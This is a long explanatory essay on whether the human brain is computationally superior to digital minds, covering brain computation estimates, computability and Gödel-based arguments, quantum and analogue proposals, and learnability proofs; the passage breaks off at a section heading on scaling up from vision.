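# Is the human brain computationally superior to digital minds, and should machine minds be judged by human standards?

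## What is being compared, and what "superior" could mean

Scientists and philosophers have compared the human brain with digital computers since the 1940s, when the first ones appeared. Both take in information, store it, transform it and produce output. Much of that output now overlaps, since people and software both write essays, prove theorems and play chess. Many people conclude from the comparison that the brain is more powerful than any digital system, or more efficient, or a better learner, and use this to forecast what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do. The term "digital mind" covers any system that runs on digital hardware and does cognitive work, such as a program that answers questions in English. The term does not imply that the system is conscious.

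### The brain

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, the cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals, and roughly as many cells of other types. About 16 billion of the neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, according to the 2024 review *The uniqueness of the human brain*. Neurons connect at synapses. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a survey for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and between 10^14 and 10^15 in all. The brain runs on about 20 watts.

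Even the famous figure of 86 billion neurons rests on thin evidence. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, the mathematician Alain Goriely (2024) traced it to a 2009 study of four male brains, whose counts ran from about 79 to 95 billion. A later study using the same method found an average of about 67 billion in five elderly women. Goriely concluded that the data support only a range of 61 to 99 billion. Lent (2025), who helped develop the counting method, defended the older figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. The disagreement matters little for a comparison with machines, because it changes the neuron count by less than a third either way, while the number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of ten.

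A neuron receives signals mainly through branching extensions called dendrites and sends signals out along a single long fibre called an axon. Pumps in its membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions different inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across the membrane. Incoming signals raise or lower this voltage. If it reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and a brief electrical spike travels down the axon to the synapses at its tips.

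A typical synapse is a narrow gap between the axon of one neuron and a dendrite of another, which signals cross chemically. An arriving spike lets calcium into the tip of the axon, and the calcium can trigger the release of neurotransmitters. These molecules drift across the gap and bind to receptors on the other side, opening more channels and moving the second neuron toward or away from its own threshold. Neuroscientists call the expected size of this effect the synaptic weight. Weights change with the history of activity on both sides of the gap, and these changes are a large part of how a brain learns. The process is also noisy. The chance that a spike releases any neurotransmitter ranges from less than one in ten at some axon tips to more than nine in ten at others.

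Brains also signal through chemicals that spread across whole regions, direct electrical junctions between cells, and perhaps the supporting cells known as glia. How much these matter for thinking is an open question. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions. Carlsmith cites a 2017 experiment that suggests better instruments may not be enough. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, every part of which they could observe and alter. The methods detected structure in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

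### Digital neural networks

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed treating each neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, and suggested that a network of these devices could carry out simple calculations. They wanted to describe the nervous system, but they also described the first artificial neural network, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025).

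The units of a modern neural network pass numbers to one another. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Suppose a unit receives 0.5 and 2, and its weights are 0.8 and −0.1. The products are 0.4 and −0.2, so the unit sends their sum, 0.2, to the next layer. Calculating that sum took two multiplications and one addition. Each such arithmetic operation on two numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and engineers rate hardware by how many it can perform per second (FLOP/s).

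The network's parameters are its weights and a few other adjustable numbers, and everything the network can do depends on their values. A language model, the type of network behind chatbots, takes in text that software has split into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through many layers of units, and produces a probability for each token that might come next. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

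Training sets the network's parameters. They start random, so the first predictions are useless. The training program compares the network's prediction with the token that actually came next, uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The program repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, over the training text, which the mathematician Ernesto Mordecki estimates in *Hostages* (2026) at about 10^13 words or tokens for the largest current networks. Developers then usually train the model further on sample answers and on tasks that a program can score.

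Running a trained model is called inference, and the model's parameters normally stay fixed during it. A single run takes far less computation than training. Carlsmith's example, an image classifier, needed about 10^19 FLOP to train and about 10^10 to label one picture, a billionth as much. A computer that could run a system as capable as a brain might therefore be far too small to train it. Brains have no comparable division between training and inference, because synapses keep changing while the brain works.

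People often compare parameters with synapses. Mordecki puts the largest networks at 10^11 to 10^12 parameters, though some are larger. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, for anyone to download (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The later Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same size but uses only 104 billion parameters at inference, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*. A human brain still has some 35 to 350 times as many synapses as either model has total parameters.

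That ratio is meaningful only if a parameter does about as much computation as a synapse, and nobody has shown that it does. *How Much Can Your Brain Actually Process?* (Slate, 2016) gives an example of the mistake. The New York Times had described an IBM network with a million artificial neurons as about as complex as the brain of a bee, which also has about a million neurons, but a bee's neuron is far more complicated than one of IBM's.

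### Is the brain a computer?

Comparisons of the brain with the technology of the day have a poor record. Marcus (2015) recalls in *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* that Descartes likened the brain to a hydraulic pump and Freud likened it to a steam engine. Many neuroscientists regard the computer as another of these poor comparisons. Biomedical articles also describe the brain in many other ways. Bolt and Uddin (2025), in *The Brain is…*, searched about five million of them for sentences of the form "the brain is a…" and found more than 4,000, which fell into 20 groups by meaning. The largest group described the brain as an energy-demanding organ, and one of the smaller groups described it as a "computer" or "information processor".

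Much of the disagreement comes from two uses of the word "computer." In computer science, a computer is any physical system, whatever it is made of, that could in principle carry out any algorithm (a finite set of mechanical steps) given enough time and memory. Before electronic machines, "computer" was a job title for people who did calculations with pencil and paper. A brain fits this definition because a patient person with enough paper could in principle carry out any program. In everyday use, a computer is a manufactured device that fetches instructions from memory and executes them step by step. A brain does not work this way. It processes information massively in parallel and stores memories in the same synapses that do the processing. A transistor's state also snaps to one or zero at every step, which removes small disturbances, while a tiny physical change at a synapse may alter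 the strength of the connection.

The neuroscientist Romain Brette argues in *The Brain, In Theory* (2026) that the brain is not literally a computer, because a computer must be programmable and a brain is not. Something is programmable if a user can change parts of it at will to achieve a goal. Evolution does not program brains in this sense. The genome specifies proteins and constrains development but contains no list of synaptic weights, and natural selection works on random changes without a goal. Brains do not program themselves either, because synapses change according to their own laws. A cat, for example, cannot rewire itself to play chess. McCulloch and Pitts showed that a network of on-off neurons can implement any logical function, but only if somebody chooses the weights. Brette points out that by this standard a heap of loose transistors would also be a computer, since somebody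 could wire them to implement the same functions.

This is a strong argument against picturing the brain as hardware with software loaded onto it. It seems weaker against the computer scientist's definition, since a person with a pencil can follow instructions that someone else wrote, however their synapses work. David Marr, a founder of computational neuroscience, held that the brain is in a sense a computer but that "to say this without qualification is misleading", and Brette quotes the remark with approval. Whether the brain is a computer doesn't settle whether a digital machine could do everything a brain does.

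### Five claims in one

"The brain is superior" can mean at least five things. The strongest claim is that brains can compute things no digital machine can, however large or fast. If that were true, the other comparisons would matter much less.

Another claim is that the brain performs more operations per second. It is hard to say what counts as an operation in the brain, and published estimates of its FLOP/s differ by many powers of ten. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. One can work out how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge that does the same job, but the steel bridge contains no bricks to count. Computing power also depends on storing the necessary information and moving it fast enough, since a machine that cannot do both leaves its arithmetic units idle.

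The claim about energy, that the brain does more computation per joule, can be true even if the claim about speed is false. When Fujitsu's K was the most powerful supercomputer in the world, Scientific American judged that it computed four times as fast as a brain and held ten times as much data, while using enough electricity for 10,000 homes. The speed and storage comparisons depend on guesses about the brain, but the figure for K's electricity use does not.

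According to Slate, estimates of the brain's memory capacity range from 100 megabytes to 10 exabytes, a hundred-billion-fold difference. The neuroscientist Ken Miller told the magazine, "I wouldn't take any particular number too seriously".

The last claim is that people learn more than digital minds do, from less data. Researchers call the amount a learner gains from a given quantity of data its sample efficiency. Mordecki estimates that a person encounters 10^8 to 10^9 words by adulthood, at least ten thousand times fewer than a large language model does in training.

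A pocket calculator is superior to a human brain by some of these measures and inferior by others. A person may need five minutes to multiply two eight-digit numbers, during which a 20-watt brain uses 6,000 joules. A solar calculator finishes at once and draws less than a thousandth of a watt, so the brain uses millions of times as much energy. Yet the calculator holds only a few numbers in memory, learns nothing, and, if it is a basic model, can compute only the handful of functions on its keys. Its speed advantage is also specific to this task. Far more signals cross the brain's synapses in a second than a calculator performs steps, but a person can use hardly any of that activity for multiplication.

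### Human standards

Settling all five claims would not show whether human standards are the right ones for judging machine minds or for forecasting what they will do. Even if the brain won on every count, an exam written for people might give a misleading result for a machine, because examiners rely on facts about people, such as that a candidate who solves the hard problems can nearly always do the easy ones. An employer who wants to know whether a system can do an accountant's job would still find an accountant the obvious measure, even if the brain lost on every count. Slate makes the related point that aeroplanes beat birds at speed and at carrying loads but cannot heal themselves or reproduce. Whether that is a failing depends on what one wants an aeroplane for. Critics use the term "anthropocentric bias" for holding a system to human standards without showing that they apply.

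The philosophers John Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose doubted, for different reasons, that digital computers could do everything a human mind does. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected that they could, and based forecasts on when available hardware would match the brain. Carlsmith continues that line of work but warns that having enough hardware does not guarantee having the right software. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, call it a category error to rank AI against individual people, because they regard human intelligence as social, embodied and collective. Others accept the comparison but think that tests and forecasts built around people give a distorted picture of machines. Their opponents reply that people already know what a human score means, and that most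 of the work anyone wants from a machine is work that people do now.

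## Whether brains can compute what digital machines cannot

Faster hardware and better engineering can close gaps in speed and energy use, but they would not help a digital mind with a task that no digital machine can carry out. Philosophers and scientists have offered four main arguments that brains can do such tasks, or that machines could never in practice learn to do what brains do. Judging these arguments requires a precise definition of "can compute".

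### Computability and the Church–Turing thesis

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on an endless paper tape, one square at a time, by following a finite table of rules. For a given state of the machine and the symbol it reads, a rule specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. A function is computable if some Turing machine produces the right output for every input after finitely many steps. Turing also showed that a single universal machine can imitate any other if its tape starts with a description of that machine's rules. Apart from its limited memory, an ordinary laptop is a universal machine.

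Some precisely defined functions are not computable. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. A programmer could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text, and does the opposite. When D runs on its own text, it stops if and only if it does not stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

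No single program can get every case of the halting problem right. Many individual cases are easy, but others are extremely hard. For example, mathematicians have written a program that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is false.

The logician Alonzo Church reached an equivalent definition of computability in the same year as Turing. The Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation, in a common formulation given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*. A computation is effective if a person could do it by following an algorithm, without any ingenuity. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "effective" is an informal idea. The main evidence for it is that other natural definitions of computation, such as Church's lambda calculus, cover exactly the same functions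 as Turing's.

According to the encyclopedia, writers on the philosophy of mind often misunderstand the thesis. It concerns people who follow instructions, and by itself it implies nothing about what a brain or any other physical object can do. *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) recounts that the philosopher Jack Copeland has pressed this point to leave room for "hypercomputing" machines, which would compute things that Turing's machines cannot. On Copeland's reading, machines might be able to outdo people who follow rules, which is the reverse of the usual claim that brains can outdo machines.

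A separate, physical thesis does cover brains. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) states it as the claim that a function is physically calculable if and only if a Turing machine can compute it. This claim about nature could turn out to be false. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) points out that each theory of physics has its own version of the thesis, and that some versions may be true and others false. The physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger principle, that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system.

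If the physical thesis is true and the brain is a physical system, then a Turing machine can compute any function that a brain can. *Computation and the Brain*, a reference article, accepts this conclusion in what it describes as a very abstract sense. (The article also states that a Turing machine could execute any well-defined function, which the halting problem shows to be wrong.)

The conclusion leaves open how difficult this would be in practice. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) objects that simulating a brain from the laws of physics would require the initial quantum state of about 10^26 interacting particles and of the environment with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody will ever measure all that. But the objection applies only to building a digital mind by simulating the brain's physics, which is an unlikely approach. Engineers can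 reproduce what a pocket calculator does without simulating its atoms. Showing that brains differ in kind from digital machines would require finding something brains do that no program could do by any method.

### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

The philosopher John Lucas thought mathematics supplied an example. His 1961 argument relies on a theorem about formal systems that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof so exact that a machine could check every step. Gödel found a way to code statements about proofs as statements about whole numbers. For any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, this let him construct an arithmetical statement, G, which in effect means "F does not prove this statement". If F proved G, G would be false, and F would contradict itself. So if F is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, then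 F does not prove G, and G is true.

Lucas argued that any machine is a concrete version of some formal system. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a statement G that it cannot produce as true. A human mathematician, he argued, can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, and so can do something the machine cannot. He concluded that, since this works for every machine, no machine is equivalent to a human mind.

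The usual reply is that Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Mathematicians can reasonably claim to know this about simple systems that logicians have studied for a century. But Lucas needs it for a system that matches the mathematician's own reasoning, and such a system might have billions of rules, too many for anyone to survey. Careful people have also been wrong about the consistency of far simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902, while the second volume of that work was in press, Bertrand Russell wrote to him to point out a contradiction in the system.

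The physicist Roger Penrose developed a version meant to avoid this reply. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025), which argues against both Lucas and Penrose, quotes its starting assumption that F "encapsulates all the humanly accessible methods of mathematical proof". A mathematician who learned this, and who trusted those methods, could apply Gödel's reasoning to F and see the truth of a statement that F cannot prove, so F would not contain all human methods after all. But this contradiction arises only if someone can know both that F captures human reasoning and that human reasoning is sound. People might be machines that can never know both about themselves. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Penrose's, that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems in arithmetic that people can never solve.

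People seem to face similar limits. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley used the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", which everyone except Lucas can consistently assert. Lucas's inability to do so shows nothing interesting about his intelligence, and a machine's inability to prove its own G may show just as little about the machine's.

Turing answered the argument in 1950, before Lucas made it. He accepted that any particular machine has limits, but noted that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of them. He added that people give wrong answers too often to be very pleased when a machine does. He also wrote that "there would be no question of triumphing simultaneously over *all* machines", since another machine might correctly answer the question that one got wrong.

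Another problem with Lucas's argument is its premise that the machine never contradicts itself. Mathematicians contradict themselves and find and correct the errors later, and a program can do the same by guessing, checking and revising.

*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) extends Gödel's reasoning to language models. Each round of training changes the model's weights and so produces a new finite system with its own undecidable statement, and no amount of further training removes them all. Even if this argument is right, it gives people an advantage only if they escape the same regress. If brains are finite systems, a person who learns also changes from one such system to another, but whether brains are finite is the point in dispute. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that Penrose does not always deny that thinking is computation of some kind.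 Penrose proposes that it may be a kind that no Turing machine can match.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Lucas and Penrose argued from logic, but much of their view's appeal came from experience. Until recently, only people produced deep mathematical ideas, while computers did calculations and checked cases.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's language model, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). Mathematicians had been trying to prove it for 167 years. Alpöge said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

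The proof was 17 million lines long, so a person reading one line a second without stopping would need more than six months to finish it. It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein then ran separate checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), which confirmed the original proof, a 76,000-line version, and a more general result about related functions.

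The proof shows that machines can do more than routine mathematics and can contribute essential steps to a deep and famous problem. It does not show what Claude would have done without Alpöge, who guided the approach until near the end. Someone could still hold that real insight requires more than finding proofs, such as grasping why a theorem is true. But a machine's lack of insight in that sense would no longer be a reason to expect it to fail at a particular problem.

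The proof does not change the logical argument. Lucas and Penrose claimed that each consistent machine has some true statement it cannot prove, not that any particular famous theorem was beyond machines. Gödel's theorem guarantees that there is such a statement for Lean's logic, as for any other system of its kind. The proof settles one case of the halting problem, because it is now certain that the program searching for a violation of the Riemann hypothesis will run forever, but it does not provide a method for all cases. It also shows how far mathematicians and machines rely on the same assumption. Anyone who accepts the proof trusts that Lean's rules are consistent, and if they are, they cannot be used to prove their own consistency.

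### Quantum effects in the brain

Penrose accepted the Gödel argument and asked what physics could let a brain do something no computer can. If mathematical understanding is not computable, and a computer can simulate all the known laws of physics, then the brain must use physics that nobody has yet discovered. Penrose looked for it in quantum mechanics. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several possible states, but a measurement always finds just one of them. Penrose suggested that gravity causes superpositions to collapse into single states, and that the outcome of a collapse is neither computable nor purely random. The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this happens in microtubules, the hollow protein tubes that act as scaffolding and transport tracks inside neurons and other cells.

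The main physical objection is decoherence, in which contact with surrounding particles quickly destroys the relations between the parts of a superposition that a quantum computation relies on. To limit this, engineers isolate most quantum computers and cool many of them close to absolute zero, whereas the brain is warm and wet. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that superpositions in neurons and microtubules would last between 10^-20 and 10^-13 seconds. Neurons take about a thousandth of a second or longer to act, at least ten billion times as long. Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different model from theirs. Their corrected figure was 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds, still shorter than a spike, though they argued that gel and ordered water around the microtubules could extend it.

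More recent experiments have neither confirmed the proposal nor ruled it out. In 2024 a group led by the neuroscientist Michael Wiest gave rats a drug that binds to microtubules and stabilises them. The rats took about 69 seconds longer on average to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. This suggests that microtubules are involved in how anaesthetics work, but a drug that changes a neuron's skeleton could cause this delay in many ways that involve no quantum computation. Also in 2024, Nathan Babcock and colleagues found that microtubules re-emit more of the ultraviolet light they absorb than their separate protein units do, which fits a collective quantum effect. Neither experiment detected computation in microtubules. Sandro Donadi and colleagues tested the idea that gravity causes quantum collapse. In an underground laboratory in Italy, they looked for the faint radiation that the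 simplest version of the idea predicts and did not find it.

Even if the brain turns out to be an ordinary quantum computer, it would compute nothing that a classical computer cannot, given enough time and memory. The state of n quantum bits corresponds to a list of 2^n numbers, and each step of a quantum computation is a rule for updating the list. A classical machine can store the list and apply the rule to any precision required. For 50 quantum bits the list has about 10^15 entries, and for 300 it has more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer's advantage is therefore efficiency, and it may be enormous. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* reports a widely held conjecture that quantum mechanics makes it possible to efficiently compute some functions that Turing machines cannot compute efficiently.

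Human abilities show little sign of a quantum advantage. The standard example of a task where a quantum computer should far outperform the best known classical methods is finding the prime factors of a large number, and people are very bad at it. Engineers could also build digital minds that use quantum hardware. Penrose and Hameroff need the undiscovered, non-computable physics to argue that brains differ in kind from digital machines, and the main reason to believe in that physics is the argument from Gödel.

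### Analogue signals and living material

Another argument requires no new physics. Voltages and chemical concentrations in the brain vary continuously, while a digital machine stores every quantity with a fixed number of digits. A continuous quantity can in principle take infinitely many digits to write exactly, so a brain might hold and process information that no digital machine could represent.

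The computer scientist Hava Siegelmann studied idealised neural networks of this kind in the 1990s. If a network's weights can be any real numbers, with unlimited precision, it can compute functions that no Turing machine can. Suppose all possible programs are numbered, and the nth binary digit of a weight is 1 if the nth program stops and 0 if it does not. A network that can read these digits can solve the halting problem. But it does not work out the answers, because somebody would have had to put them in the weight beforehand. *Neurodynamical Computing at the Information Boundaries of Intelligent Systems*, which discusses claims that such networks are "hypercomputational", concludes that complex continuous dynamics are not enough to explain thinking. It adds that even a simple test, such as whether two quantities are equal, requires a discrete jump.

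Noise removes the theoretical advantage. Suppose a neuron's voltage varies over a range of 100 millivolts and noise shifts it by about a tenth of a millivolt. Other cells can then distinguish roughly 1,000 levels, or about 10 bits of information, and any further digits change randomly from moment to moment. A 32-bit number in a computer distinguishes over four billion levels. In 1998 Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that common forms of noise, even in very small amounts, leave analogue networks no more powerful than a machine with a fixed number of states, which is weaker than a Turing machine. Synapses release neurotransmitter unreliably, so their noise is far greater than these very small amounts.

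The blog post *biological computation and the nature of software* (SelfAwarePatterns, 2025) makes the same point with recorded music. Digitizing an analogue recording introduces rounding errors, but these are harmless if they are smaller than the variation between playings of the original.

Brain activity may well be chaotic, so that tiny differences grow until they change what a person does. In that case, no digital copy would follow a particular brain for long, but the same brain would also diverge from its first run if it were restarted from the same state with slightly different noise. A copy needs the same abilities to be as capable as the original, but it does not need to think the same thoughts at the same moments.

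The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru give a more sophisticated version of the argument, which they call biological computationalism and summarise in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026). In their view, computation in the brain mixes discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous processes, such as voltage fields and the diffusion of ions, and each constantly alters the other. The brain's software cannot be cleanly separated from its hardware, because changing an ion channel also changes the computation. The brain's limited energy supply also affects what it can represent and how it learns. They conclude that in the brain "the algorithm is the substrate", whereas current AI systems mostly simulate functions on hardware designed for a different style of computing.

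The paper *Biological computation* similarly argues, using hearts and flytraps as examples, that living things have no clean separation between computation and physical action. An engineered computation is usually independent of its medium, so the same program could run on electronic or mechanical parts. The paper claims only a more limited "medium flexibility" for living systems.

Much of this is plausible as a description of brains, but it is less clear how it limits what digital machines can do. If a voltage field affects behaviour, a simulation can include the field, though this takes more computation. SelfAwarePatterns adds that engineers separate software from hardware for convenience. That convenience played no role in evolution, so the two could be entangled in the brain even if thinking does not depend on their entanglement.

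A simulated heart pumps no blood, so the material matters for a heart, but a simulated calculator still produces real sums. Proofs, plans and translations are more like sums, since a correct proof is just as correct if a simulation wrote it. Milinkovic and Aru seem to accept this. They write that scaling up digital AI may not be enough for consciousness or "mind-like cognition", but that this is not because digital systems "can't become more capable". Their theory is mainly about what kind of system could have a mind, and it sets no limit on performance.

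### Whether human-like thinking is too hard to learn

The arguments so far concern what a machine could compute with unlimited time. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts that human thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that a program that behaves like a person exists in principle. But it claims to prove that machine learning cannot find such a program in a realistic amount of time.

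Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, n. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes n^3 steps takes a million, and one that takes 2^n steps takes about 10^30. A machine that performs 10^18 steps per second would finish the first at once and the second in about 40,000 years.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Each item of data pairs a situation s with something that a person might do in it. From these samples, Dr. Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, that picks human-like behaviours slightly more often than chance:

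Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation s, n is the length of the situation's description, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, though no faster than one over some fixed power of n. If 5 of 100 behaviours are human-like, a random choice succeeds 5% of the time, and the program has to do only a little better. Dr. Ingenia also needs only a small probability of finding such a program.

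The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be intractable. A solver receives sample yes-or-no questions with their answers, and is promised that either a short, efficient program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver must say which is true. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked. One could run it on the samples, test the resulting program on fresh ones, and repeat this several times. If the best program beat guessing, a good predictor must exist, and if none did, there is almost certainly no such predictor. This would make Perfect-vs-Chance tractable, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so the fast learning method cannot exist.

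The paper concludes that AI systems built in the next few decades will be at best "decoys" that fail to match human behaviour even approximately. It draws the same conclusion about parts of cognition such as language and perception.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out a gap between the proof and this conclusion. The informal description of the problem concerns data about human behaviour, but the proof requires a method that works on any data that a fast program could generate. Data about human chess moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess, while the wider class includes data scrambled by cryptographic functions designed to be impossible to predict. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that, given standard assumptions, no fast method can learn everything in a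 class that wide.

Guerzhoy shows the problem by substitution. The proof uses no facts about people, so it still works if one replaces "human-like behaviour" with "the right labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. It would then imply that learning to label those photographs well is intractable, yet a neural network did so in 2012. The same argument would imply that learning whether a picture is mostly dark or mostly light is intractable. A learning method can succeed when its built-in assumptions suit the structure of the data, as those of the 2012 network suited natural images.

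One could try to repair the argument by claiming that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes the hardest cases. Guerzhoy replies that people have little working memory and do such calculations on paper, and that a learner that could see the intermediate steps might have a much easier task. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that learning human behaviour is intractable, not that it is tractable.

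Existing language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, which is all the formal definition requires. This does not refute the theorem, which describes how difficulty grows as situations become longer and so cannot be contradicted by any test on situations of ordinary length. But the theorem also does not show that the difficulty begins anywhere near the lengths people face.

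If the theorem did apply to human-like thinking, it would raise the question of how evolution, which is also a search process, produced brains. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020), which van Rooij co-wrote, argues that limits on tractable computation apply to evolution "just the same", because random mutation and selection cannot outperform every efficient algorithm. It proves that adapting several proposed designs for a mind to an arbitrary environment is intractable. A related paper, *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, finds that letting the mind and its environment evolve together does not remove the difficulty.

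Since brains exist, something must have made evolution's task easier than the worst case. Rich and colleagues suggest that the world may be "friendly", tending to present solvable problems. They may well be right, but a friendly world would also help people who train machines. Guerzhoy argues that anyone who thinks a physical process cannot tractably produce human-level language must either believe that such language arose on Earth by an exponentially unlikely accident or give up the standard assumption that some problems with easily checked solutions are intractable.

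Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that evolution had no target and produced some intelligent animal or other, whereas Dr. Ingenia has to match the behaviour of one particular species. This distinction is fair, and it might answer the objection about evolution. But it would also make the theorem much less relevant to ability, because a machine can be very good at a task without doing it as a person would. Chess programs have beaten every human champion for years with moves that few people would have chosen.

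## How much computing power the brain has

If a digital machine can in principle do whatever a brain does, the next question is how fast it would have to be. Carlsmith estimated how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough for a computer running the right program to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do. The estimate is of a sufficient speed because the brain has no floating-point operations to count. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods: modeling the brain's cells, scaling up from a part of the brain that software can imitate, comparing communication between neurons with communication inside computers, and calculating how much computation the brain's energy supply could support.

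### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith gives most weight to modelling the cells, which he calls the mechanistic method. A cell affects the rest of the brain only through the signals it sends, so a model that reproduces those signals accurately can leave out most of what happens inside the cell.

The calculation starts with the number of spikes that reach synapses each second. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, but the average firing rate is harder to pin down. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates used 100 as the average. Spikes cost energy, however. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1:

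10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes at synapses per second

In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by the synaptic weight, which takes one addition. At a real synapse the effect builds up and fades over some milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP for this. Carlsmith's upper figure is 100, which leaves room for other complications:

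10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but this step can take just as much computation. A program has to update a synapse only when a spike arrives, whereas it may have to check every neuron a thousand times a second or more. Depending on the model, Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. For 10^11 neurons, that again gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

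Nobody knows well how much computation learning adds. Carlsmith guesses that it also fits within 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, partly because gradient descent only about doubles or triples the computation needed to run an artificial network, and partly because many of the changes involved in learning are slow. He expects the brain's other signals to add little, because hormone-like chemicals spread slowly and reach whole groups of cells at once, and glia use far less energy than neurons.

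The range could be too low or too high. If a program had to update every synapse each millisecond, rather than only when a spike arrived, the estimate would start at 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. But counting parts can greatly overstate how much a machine computes. Carlsmith applies the same method to the V100, an Nvidia chip with about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks 10^9 times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might assume one operation per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14, so that estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

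Recordings suggest that about ten variables can summarise the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons, so a model of every cell may repeat the same computation many times. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower estimates of the brain's computing power more convincing than those for higher ones.

### Scaling up from vision

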